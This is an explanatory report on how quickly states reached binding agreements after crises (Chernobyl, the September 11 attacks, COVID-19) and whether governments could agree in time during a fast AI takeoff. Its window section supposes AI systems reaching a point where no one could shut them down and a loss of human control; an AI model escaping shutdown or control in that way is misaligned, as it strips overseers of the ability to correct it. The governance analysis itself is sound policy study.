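# How fast states can agree after a sudden crisis, and whether a fast AI takeoff would leave them time

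## What has to happen between a shock and a working agreement?

When a disaster exposes a danger that crosses borders, states often respond with new international rules, which have taken anywhere from weeks to years to adopt. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to suppress the financing of terrorism. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, states took 153 days to adopt two conventions on nuclear accidents. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, its member states took 1,937 days to adopt a Pandemic Agreement.

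The spread matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research. If governments take the danger seriously only after a disaster, they will have to negotiate while the technology is still advancing, and they may not finish before AI is too advanced for any agreement to control.

The three figures make the slower cases look faster than they were, because they stop at different points. The terrorism decision, Resolution 1373, bound all UN members on day 17, but the Chernobyl conventions were not yet binding on day 153. The early notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, day 184, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Pandemic Agreement is still not binding on any state. States cannot even sign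 it until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the products made from them, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). In November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave a target of May 2027 for that annex, more than seven years after the emergency declaration.

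### The stages of a response

A shock is an event that suddenly makes a danger visible to governments and the public, through harm, a near miss or a demonstrated capability. Writers on AI governance usually call it a warning shot. The response time runs from the shock until states are bound by an agreement and carrying it out.

Somebody has to notice the event. Soviet authorities tried to conceal the Chernobyl explosion, but workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected the radiation two days later, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics. Other countries can detect fallout that crosses their borders, but they may not detect a failure inside an AI company's data centre. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), points out that private companies control most of the relevant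 data on AI capabilities and failures.

Investigators then have to establish the cause. Radioactive traces led clearly to a Soviet reactor, but states still dispute whether COVID-19 began with an animal or in a laboratory, and The Option Space treats that dispute as a notable barrier to quick cooperation. It expects the cause of an AI incident to be even harder to establish. If an AI system brought down a power grid, the fault might lie with the model's own behaviour, the way a company deployed it, or an attacker. In negotiations, a government that suspects sabotage by a rival will ask for something quite different from one that suspects a badly trained model.

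States can take a long time just to decide to negotiate. WHO's members didn't set up a body to negotiate the pandemic agreement until December 2021, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). By then, more than a third of the 1,937 days it took to reach an agreement had passed. Drafting took 13 formal rounds and ended on 16 April 2025. The members formally approved the text little over a month later.

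An adopted treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and only once enough have done so for it to enter into force. Governments then have to implement it at home by passing laws, naming responsible authorities and instructing companies. The last step is verification, in which each state checks that the others are complying.

These stages can overlap. The Soviet Union disclosed the full extent of the Chernobyl damage only on 25 August 1986, and states adopted the conventions 32 days later. States can agree to warn their neighbours of an accident without knowing exactly why a reactor exploded, but a rule limiting how companies may train AI systems would depend much more on knowing what went wrong.

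### What a crisis can compress

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". In their account, authority temporarily concentrates in a few officials, regulators or experts, who can then bypass the people who would normally block a decision. Decisions come fast if others accept that authority, but the response fragments or stalls if they contest it.

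That account of political delay fits the political stages: the decision to negotiate, adoption and consent. Three states consented to the notification convention on the day it was adopted.

Urgency can speed up drafting, because diplomats can work through the night on wording, but it does not resolve a deep conflict of interest. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), the Pandemic Agreement won its votes only because countries postponed the most contentious details, and an eighth round of talks on the annex had produced little. Poorer countries want guaranteed access to vaccines in return for sharing pathogen data, and richer ones want the data to flow quickly and freely. Even without such a dispute, the time needed varies widely. The Option Space gives 14 months for the treaty banning landmines, whose sponsors used a special fast-track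 process, and nine years for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

A crisis does much less to speed up fact-finding, which depends on evidence and access to it, or the slow work states must do at home. Even Resolution 1373 gave states 90 days to report on what they had done, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The first reports were therefore due 107 days after the September 11 attacks.

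Verification is probably the hardest stage of an AI agreement to speed up. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). They add that companies still own most of the technical tests of model behaviour. Inspectors need methods that both sides trust, and public fear after a crisis cannot produce them.

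Not every shock speeds up agreement. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no treaty, and the Fukushima accident of 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding action plan.

### The instruments, from fastest to slowest

How much of this work states must do depends on the kind of instrument they choose. The instruments below are in order of how many formal steps each needs, which is only a guide to the shortest possible time.

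Leaders can issue a joint statement within hours because it needs only their own agreement, but it isn't legally binding. The declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was one such statement.

A hotline or notification channel commits the governments at each end to keep a line open and, in some versions, to report certain events. It needs only their consent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963, some eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. States took less time to agree on the Chernobyl conventions, so a simple instrument is not always quicker to agree. States can also write a channel into a treaty. Article 7 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires each party to name a contact point that is continuously available.

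A Chapter VII resolution is a decision of the UN Security Council under the part of the UN Charter that deals with threats to peace. It can bind all UN members at once, including those that had no vote on it. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001), for example, introduces a list of duties with the words "Decides that all States shall". No parliament has to ratify such a decision, because states agreed when they joined the UN "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", under Article 25 of the Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*. They therefore completed ratification, the slowest stage of treaty-making, decades before the crisis.

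A Security Council resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must also concur, so any one of them can veto it. The two countries that lead in AI are both permanent members, so the Council could bind the rest of the world quickly, but it could bind Washington or Beijing only if neither objected.

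A bilateral treaty binds only its two parties, who decide between themselves whether signature is enough or each must also ratify. Covering only two states may be less of a limitation for AI, because so much frontier development happens in two countries, but the treaty could not restrain a third.

A multilateral treaty can have the widest reach, but it also has the most stages. It binds a state only if that state consents, so any state that dislikes the text can stay out.

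### Adoption, ratification and entry into force

News reports often fail to distinguish these steps, and a treaty that a headline calls "agreed" or even "signed" may have no legal force. Under many treaties, a government that has signed can still decide later whether to join. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes internationally "its consent to be bound by a treaty". Governments often need their legislature's approval before they can ratify, which can take years.

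The threshold for entry into force varies by treaty. The notification convention took effect thirty days after only three states had consented, and Article 12 let a state consent by signature alone, without ratification. The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications.

A low threshold brings a treaty into force early, but the treaty still doesn't bind states that have not consented to it. Ratification can take years, as the Dutch government's treaty database shows under *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Australia signed on the first day, ratified almost a year later and became a party in October 1987. Algeria signed in September 1987 and ratified in January 2004. Afghanistan also signed on the first day, but the database lists no ratification. An AI treaty could likewise be in force among dozens of countries but not the few that build the most capable systems, in which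 case the date of entry into force would mean little.

### Provisional application

States can partly avoid this delay by applying a treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows them to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have otherwise agreed to it. The notification convention, for example, allows a state to declare, on signing or at any later date before the convention is in force for it, that it will apply the convention provisionally.

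The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, concluded in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) that provisional application normally creates a legally binding duty, and that a state that breaches that duty incurs international responsibility. Provisional application can also start almost as soon as the text is finished. Britain and the European Union concluded their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, though those two days don't include the negotiation.

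Provisional application has two weaknesses in an emergency. A government's own constitution may restrict what it can apply before its legislature has approved the treaty, and the International Law Commission says explicitly that provisional application is not a "means of bypassing domestic procedures". A state can also leave easily. Unless states have agreed otherwise, it only has to notify the others that it does not intend to become a party, and the commission decided against adding a general notice period. A full party to the notification convention, by contrast, remains bound for a year after giving notice. This difference matters considerably in an agreement between rivals who each fear that the other will leave.

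### The window, and the test

Whether states can agree in time depends on how fast the technology advances as well as how fast diplomacy moves. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Capability gains are irreversible if they leave states unable to restore effective human control, or a balance between powers, by agreement. That might happen because no one could shut down the AI systems any longer, or because one state had gained so large a lead that the others had nothing left to bargain with.

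The window is the time between a publicly visible AI shock and irreversible capability gains. Political scientists use "policy window" differently, to mean the period when public attention makes large changes possible. That period matters too, because it ends when attention moves on, and states could miss it even with plenty of time left before capability gains become irreversible.

Agreement comes in time only if the response time is shorter than the window. Write *S* for the date of the shock, *A* for the date on which states are bound by an agreement and are carrying it out, and *I* for the date on which capability gains become irreversible. The response time is *A* − *S*, the window is *I* − *S*, and the test is

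*A* − *S* < *I* − *S*.

The date of the shock cancels out, so the only requirement is that *A* come before *I*. The date still matters in practice. If states don't begin until the shock, each month it is delayed leaves them one month less to do the same amount of work.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability gains become irreversible twelve months after takeoff begins. A shock six months before takeoff would leave states eighteen months, enough to repeat the Chernobyl conventions with about a year to spare. A shock nine months into takeoff would leave about 90 days. A measure like Resolution 1373, on the same timetable, would bind states well within that time, but their first reports on carrying it out would be due 107 days after the shock, about 17 days too late.

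Nobody could know *I* in advance, and governments might recognise the date only after it had passed. The leading states or companies could perhaps delay it by suspending their riskiest work while negotiators met. A weak but immediate commitment could therefore give negotiators time to agree on a stronger one.

The window can also be zero or negative. If the first event that alarms the public is itself the loss of control, or comes after a decisive lead has opened up in secret, *I* falls on or before *S*. No response could then be quick enough, and states would have only the rules and controls already in place.

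## How did states conclude two nuclear accident conventions within five months of Chernobyl?

States adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across its borders. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms for requesting and providing help. The Option Space cites the two conventions as an example of a warning shot that produced binding treaties within months. The example is valid, but experts had written most of the rules before the reactor exploded, and the diplomats left out almost everything governments seriously disagreed about.

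### From the explosion to binding law

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | 0 | Reactor 4 at Chernobyl explodes |
| 28 April | 2 | Workers at Forsmark in Sweden detect the fallout; Moscow admits an accident |
| 21 May | 25 | The IAEA's Board of Governors decides to convene experts to draft two agreements |
| 21 July | 86 | Government experts begin work in Vienna |
| 15 August | 111 | The experts approve both texts by consensus |
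| 25–29 August | 121–125 | Soviet specialists explain the accident at a review meeting in Vienna |
| 24–26 September | 151–153 | The IAEA's General Conference meets in special session and adopts both conventions on the last day |
| 27 October | 184 | The notification convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The assistance convention enters into force |

The Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. It had stayed silent for nearly three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), and many Western governments were indignant. The silence gave negotiators an obvious subject, because no treaty required a state to warn its neighbours of approaching fallout.

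The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, commissioned the drafting within four weeks of the explosion. Two months later, experts from 62 states met and split into three working groups, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The United States and the Soviet Union took part, as did Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. The experts spent 26 days on the texts, about a sixth of the time between the explosion and adoption. The General Conference, which includes all IAEA members, met six weeks after they finished the drafts.

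The experts also finished before the Soviet Union had officially explained why the reactor exploded. Soviet specialists gave that explanation in August, at a week-long review meeting of some 500 nuclear experts (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In his opening speech, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said that the schemes for notification and emergency response already existed and that formal adoption would follow, according to a British participant's report, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986).

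### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

Much of the drafting was done before Chernobyl. In February 1982 the IAEA's Board asked for a study of how states could help each other after a nuclear accident. The IAEA also sent out a questionnaire that year. GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that 44 of the 56 countries it counted said they might not be adequately prepared for a major radiation accident and might need outside help.

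Experts recommended that the IAEA publish a standard set of terms that states could use as a model for agreements with their neighbours or accept during an emergency. Another group worked out the terms in five days in April 1983, and the IAEA published them in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310). A further group met in May 1984, with Soviet experts attending, to consider when and how a state should warn others. Its advice became the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321), published in 1985.

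Neither document bound anyone. Much of their content nevertheless reappears in the conventions, sometimes almost word for word.

| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| When to warn | 1985, paragraph 3.1: an actual or potential release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Notification, Article 1: the same test in nearly the same words |
| What to report | 1985, paragraph 4.3.2: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | Notification, Article 5: the same items, plus the known or assumed cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
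| Whom to contact | 1985, paragraph 4.2: contact points available 24 hours a day | Notification, Article 7: contact points available continuously |
| Who directs the helpers | 1984, paragraph 2.1: the requesting state has overall control, but a leader from the assisting side runs its team | Assistance, Article 3: the same division |
| Who pays | 1984, section 5: the requesting state, unless the two sides agree otherwise | Assistance, Article 7: the requesting state, unless the helper offers free aid or waives the cost |
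| Who answers for damage | 1984, section 6: the requesting state shields helpers from claims | Assistance, Article 10: the same, but a state may opt out |
| Helpers' legal position | 1984, sections 7 and 8: privileges, immunities and duty-free entry for equipment | Assistance, Article 8: similar terms in more detail, with a partial opt-out |
| Disputes | 1984, section 10: negotiation, then arbitration | Both conventions: negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with an opt-out |

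The IAEA later published a record of the negotiations that contains working drafts of both agreements and the two sets of guidelines. The experts therefore had draft treaties to discuss and a vocabulary that many of their governments had already accepted.

The notification convention added important obligations to the 1985 guidelines, which only suggested arrangements that neighbouring states might like to make. It requires a state to notify any other state that a release may physically affect, and requires the IAEA to pass the warning on to other governments. Journalists asked Blix what difference the new agreement would have made in April, given that the Soviet Union had helped to write the guidelines. He replied, the Los Angeles Times reported, that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into obligations had taken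 considerable political will, though he found the compromise somewhat disappointing.

Some of the guidelines did not become treaty obligations. The 1985 document has a section on joint planning, which recommends cross-border exercises, compatible measuring methods and the rapid movement of monitoring teams across frontiers. The notification convention has no such duties. Iran's expert proposed that it at least mention advance emergency planning among the arrangements that states might consider making with each other. He offered to drop the word "emergency", but withdrew the proposal when the American expert still objected. The experts were working by consensus, so one objection could be enough to block even an optional clause.

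States adopted the conventions more than four and a half years after the Board's request in February 1982. They used the 153 days after the explosion to turn existing advice into law.

### How the drafters got round the dispute over weapons

The hardest argument was about nuclear weapons. Many states wanted a "full-scope" convention, which would cover every accident that spread radioactive material, including one involving a warhead or a weapons test. Iran's expert complained that two countries had blocked this and then a softer version that did not mention weapons.

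According to the summary record of the final meeting on 15 August, the American expert said that until the previous day his instructions had been to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, explicit or implicit. His government considered the hazard from such accidents too small to need detailed rules, and it also cited national security. But there was public pressure and governments wanted a text, so the United States accepted a compromise that the chairman had worked out with the nuclear-weapon states and others.

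Under the compromise, Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention doesn't cover, but they have no duty to do so. The chairman then asked the nuclear-weapon states to declare publicly that they would use the article. By the time the convention was adopted, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. France's expert had already said his government believed that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security.

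The convention does, however, cover military reactors, which was a substantial concession during the Cold War. Article 1 applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and Austria's expert noted that only weapons and weapons tests were exempt from the mandatory rules.

States overcame other objections by allowing opt-outs. A state joining either convention may reject compulsory arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A state joining the assistance convention may also reject its main provisions on immunities and on compensation. These opt-outs made it easier for states to agree, but they also mean that two parties to the same convention may have different obligations.

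The Philippine delegate complained in September that governments had been unable to study the texts thoroughly because the experts had drafted them in about a month, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987). He called this "unusual and unprecedented in treaty-making practice" but was ready to sign, subject to ratification.

### What the low threshold achieved

The General Conference adopted both texts by consensus, with 94 government delegations present, and 50 states signed immediately. The consent of three states, Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, was enough to bring the notification convention into force, according to the treaty text registered by the IAEA.

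Of these, only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. On day 184, the convention was in force but bound neither the Soviet Union nor the United States, whose Senate still had to approve it. The Philippine delegate had already pointed out that the IAEA had 113 members and that a threshold of three would not necessarily help to achieve the treaty's aims.

Representatives of most countries with operating nuclear plants said they would observe the notification rules voluntarily until the convention took effect, according to the Los Angeles Times. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which was before the conference, also contained an appeal to signatories to apply the conventions provisionally wherever possible. A government with a reactor accident in October 1986 would have found it very awkward to stay silent, but silence might not have broken the law. Day 184 is therefore the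 earliest defensible end of the response time, and most of the important states became legally bound later.

The assistance convention also needed only three states to join before it could enter into force, but it did so 122 days after the notification convention. Many governments needed new legislation before they could join, probably because the treaty exempts foreign rescue workers from arrest, lawsuits and tax.

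### What the conventions require, and where they are weak

After an accident covered by the notification convention, the state concerned must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly supply the details listed in Article 5, update them as the emergency develops, and answer affected states' requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable.

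The weak point of the duty to notify is that it applies only if a release may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. Italy's expert objected that the state where the accident happened would decide whether both conditions were met. He wanted a broader duty because people in an emergency may misjudge what is going to happen or fail to follow procedures.

Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation of Chernobyl, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would spread beyond Soviet borders. A government making the same mistake after 1986 could believe that it had no duty to notify. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that a state also be required to give notice whenever a release led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Soviet authorities evacuated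 Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on 27 April, a day before the alarm at Forsmark. The proposed rule would have required a warning then, even if Moscow believed that the contamination would stay within Soviet borders. Some experts argued that the proposal exceeded their mandate, and it went into an annex.

The assistance convention allows states to refuse to help, but a state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and say on what terms. Parties must also identify, within the limits of their capabilities, the experts, equipment and materials they could make available. The IAEA Bulletin (1987) describes the agency as channelling this information and coordinating the aid. Sweden's expert expected the agreed rules to save time when personnel and equipment had to cross borders quickly.

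Neither convention provides for inspections or penalties. A state that suspects another of concealing an accident can ask for consultations. If the dispute lasts a year, the state can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other state has opted out, but by then any warning would be useless.

### How states have used them

The IAEA notification convention now has 136 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and four international organisations. Officials responsible for both conventions meet regularly and held their eleventh meeting in Vienna in June 2022. Brazil requested help under the assistance convention as early as 1987, after scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine in Goiânia and spread its radioactive contents.

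The clearest apparent failure of notification came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. French and German specialists traced it to the southern Urals region, but Russia denied that any of its plants had released it. No state reported an accident, so Europeans learned of the release from their own instruments, as they had after Chernobyl. It is debatable whether anyone broke the convention, because the concentrations measured in Europe were too low to endanger health there, and a government could say that the release lacked "radiological safety significance" for other states.

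### The harder questions took years

Several governments wanted much more than the two conventions in September 1986. The Philippine delegate pointed out that international nuclear safety standards were only recommendations and called for minimum standards that states would commit to. Panama wanted a binding agreement on compensation. In a draft resolution that the IAEA circulated during the special session, Austria asked for negotiations on a liability treaty. Austria also asked states to consider drafting binding safety standards in time for the following year's conference, and noted that specialised IAEA staff might check whether plants complied.

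The draft final document instead reaffirmed that each country with nuclear activities "is itself responsible" for their safety. Safety standards affect the design and operation of plants that a government has already built, and outside checks would expose those plants to foreign inspectors. A duty to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency after an accident requires much less of a government.

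States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in 1996. They began drafting it only in the 1990s, so the negotiations took much less than eight years, but the wait before drafting also counts as response time. The convention gave the IAEA no power to enforce safety standards. It leaves each government in charge of its own plants and relies on the parties to review one another's reports.

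Liability was at least as difficult. West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl, mostly contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA (2019) report that states have since significantly reinforced the existing liability treaties and created a new global regime. Yet Suttenberg (2016) finds that the rules are still less clear when a serious accident damages the environment across a border, as it did in 1986, than when the damage stays within one country.

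### Does severity explain the speed?

The simplest explanation is that Chernobyl was so terrible that governments had to act. Three Mile Island seems to support this, because no treaty followed that 1979 American accident, which released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, although some 140,000 people left the area. According to The Option Space, other governments studied the accident and changed their own training and emergency plans. The IAEA reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending expert teams to plants whose governments invited them. But American regulators could correct on their own the failures that Three Mile Island revealed, whereas Chernobyl exposed a gap in states' duties to one another.

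Three Mile Island may still have helped prepare the later treaties. Austria told the IAEA's General Conference in 1979 that the agency needed to pay more attention to the cross-border effects of nuclear plants, and it welcomed the expert groups on assistance and information exchange that followed in 1982. It is uncertain how far the American accident caused that work.

Fukushima, which has the same severity rating as Chernobyl, fits the explanation less well. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* (2011) describes strong early momentum after the March 2011 accident, with the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, calling for reform and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, pressing for deep changes to the international rules. IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan that September, about six months after the accident, which was only slightly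 longer than the Chernobyl conventions took to adopt.

Despite their equal ratings, the two accidents differed in the harm they caused. Burns (2012), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, notes that the Japanese accident released less radioactive material than Chernobyl, and most of the fallout drifted over the Pacific rather than onto neighbouring countries. The simple explanation could therefore still hold if one counts only damage across borders, but the legal position had also changed. By 2011 states already had treaties on notification, assistance and nuclear safety, so no comparable gap remained for a short new convention to fill. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013) reports that parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held an extraordinary meeting to consider what the accident meant for their review process. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on the design of nuclear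 plants, but the parties could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration in 2015 instead.

Three accidents are too few to separate all these influences. Comparing the rules that followed Chernobyl is a better test, because the explosion, the fallout and the public anger were the same for all of them. States agreed on notification rules in 153 days and safety rules in eight years, but reached only a partial settlement on liability. Severity cannot explain that difference. The rules differed in how much they would burden governments and in how much of their content governments had already worked out.

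The accident's severity helped bring delegations to Vienna. Once there, they could agree more easily because the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which had both nuclear specialists and treaty drafters. The Option Space argues that without such a body, states would probably have spent years creating a forum, because neither bloc would have trusted a conference called by the other. This claim is counterfactual, but it is plausible given that drafting took four weeks in an existing institution.

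Governments also shared an interest in saving nuclear power. In the three days before adoption, many delegations said that the agreements would help to restore public confidence in it. Italy's expert had warned in August that his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear energy without public support. The accident had embarrassed the Soviet Union and angered its neighbours, but most governments on both sides wanted to keep their reactors running. Promising to warn each other of accidents required little of them and made that policy easier to defend.

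## How did the Security Council bind every state within 17 days of 11 September 2001?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council imposed new duties on all 189 members of the United Nations at once, whereas the Chernobyl conventions bound each state only when it consented. The Council did not need members to consent again, and diplomats had already negotiated much of the text for a treaty that hardly any states had joined.

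### From condemnation to orders

On 12 September, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1368, and its members broke with tradition by standing to vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001). The resolution recognised the right of self-defence and described any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security. It called on all states to help bring those responsible for the attacks to justice, but did not order them to do anything.

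NATO, the Western military alliance, met the same day. Article 5 of its founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001) invoked the article on the condition that the attack had come from abroad. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the allies confirmed this on 2 October, day 21, after a briefing on the American investigation.

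By then the Council had already issued its orders. It could act before NATO had formally determined where the attack came from because Resolution 1373 dealt with terrorism in general and imposed the same duties whoever had hijacked the aircraft. The United States proposed the text, and Council members agreed on the wording in private. The formal meeting on 28 September ran from 10.50 to 10.53 p.m., according to the United Nations press release.

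### Why no parliament had to ratify it

States had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the UN, but the Council must find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can use Chapter VII. In Resolution 1373 it repeated its finding that any act of international terrorism is a threat to peace. Once the Council has made such a finding, it may impose measures that Articles 25 and 48 of the Charter make mandatory for all members, according to *The Sources of International Norms and Standards*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) 2003 handbook for drafting national laws against terrorist financing.

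Those measures also override other treaties. Article 103 of the Charter gives a state's Charter duties priority over its other international obligations. In a 1992 case between Libya and Britain over the Lockerbie bombing, the International Court of Justice took the provisional view that this priority extended to a Council decision.

Only part of Resolution 1373 is clearly binding. Lawyers generally treat what the Council "decides" as binding and what it "calls upon" states to do as a recommendation. The resolution uses "decides" for the duties on money and safe havens, and "calls upon" for exchanging information, screening asylum seekers, joining anti-terrorism treaties and the 90-day deadline for reports. The IMF doubts that the difference matters much to people drafting laws, because the Council set up a committee to monitor the whole resolution.

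### A treaty with four parties

Many of the resolution's binding duties came from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. The table compares the resolution with the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) and draws on the IMF's comparison.

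| Resolution 1373 | The 1999 convention |
|---|---|
| 1(b): make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts | Articles 2 and 4: the same offence in nearly the same words |
| 1(c): freeze the assets of terrorists and their helpers without delay | Article 8: identify, freeze, seize and confiscate money meant for terrorist acts |
| 1(d): stop people from making money or financial services available to terrorists | No equivalent |
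| 2(c): deny safe haven to terrorists and their financiers | No direct equivalent |
| 2(e): bring terrorists and their financiers to justice | Articles 9 and 10: investigate suspects, then prosecute or extradite them |
| 2(f): give other states "the greatest measure of assistance" in investigations | Article 12: the same phrase |
| 2(g): control borders and travel documents | Article 18: consider monitoring cash that people carry across borders |
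| 6: report to a new committee within 90 days | No equivalent |

France had proposed the convention in the autumn of 1998, so states took more than a year to negotiate it. It then needed 22 ratifications to come into force. By early April 2002 it had 26, but 22 of those came after the attacks, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on Suppression of Financing of Terrorism Comes into Force* (2002). Only four states had joined in the 20 months before September 2001, when the Council made the core of the treaty binding on every state.

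The convention entered into force on 10 April 2002, day 211. The United Nations credited the Council's appeal with speeding up ratification, although the attacks themselves must also have contributed much to the speed. Even the United States did not ratify until 26 June 2002, day 288, because Congress first had to pass the necessary legislation, according to *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (Szasz, 2002). The convention now has 191 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*.

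The Council also drew on its own earlier work. Resolution 1269 of 1999 contained some of the same ideas, but the Council had not adopted it under Chapter VII, so it did not bind states. Two other resolutions had already ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban and Osama bin Laden. Szasz traces the new monitoring committee to the Council's sanctions regimes, for which it routinely set up committees to receive states' reports.

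The drafters of Resolution 1373 omitted some of the convention's limits. Article 3 of the convention excludes most purely domestic cases, Article 8 protects third parties who acted in good faith, and Article 9 gives a detained suspect the right to contact a representative of their own country. The resolution also does not define terrorism, although the convention does.

### Reports came faster than enforcement

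By 1 April 2003, all but three of the UN's 191 members had reported to the Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all 15 Council members sat. The exceptions were São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu. Even Iraq and North Korea reported, in an effort to look compliant, according to Rosand's *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2003).

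A government can describe its laws without enforcing them, so these figures are weak evidence of compliance. The committee planned to review legislation first, then the police, border and financial bodies that would have to apply it. In April 2003, more than 18 months after the attacks, it was only beginning to discuss how to carry out the second stage and whether it needed a way to check what states were doing in practice. Its experts worked on contracts of three months to a year. The Council had not explicitly authorized it to declare a state in breach, whereas the committee on Taliban sanctions had authority to report alleged violations.

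The Council created a permanent expert staff for the committee in March 2004. The committee made its first country visit, to Morocco, a year later, about three and a half years after the attacks.

Some governments acted at once. UN monitors reported in 2002 that states had frozen about $112 million in suspected terrorist funds in the first three months, but only about $10 million more since. If people were already on a list, banks could block their accounts within hours, but to find people who were not listed, many countries had to write new criminal laws and train investigators.

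Treaty membership is a firmer measure, though it too reflects law rather than conduct. Before the attacks, only Botswana and Britain were parties to all twelve UN treaties on terrorism. By the time Rosand wrote, another 29 states had joined all twelve.

The response time for Resolution 1373 depends on how much implementation is required to count as a response. States were bound on day 17, but for years the committee had no independent way to check whether they were complying.

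### Did the Council have the right to legislate?

Costa Rica's ambassador told the General Assembly that the Council had, "for the first time in history", made law for all other states. Earlier Council orders had also bound every state, but each concerned a particular country or conflict. According to *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005), this was true even of the Council's most ambitious work in the 1990s, such as administering territories and setting up war crimes tribunals. Resolution 1373, by contrast, applied to everybody and to future cases.

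It also had no end date. Talmon (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that states can normally stop applying sanctions once the target complies, but that nobody can say when terrorism has ended.

The objection to Resolution 1373 is that 15 governments made permanent law for the rest, and any of the five permanent members could veto its repeal. Most governments could not bargain over the text or decline to join, as they can with a treaty. Paraguay's representative said that carrying out the resolution required a "representative, equitable and transparent Council".

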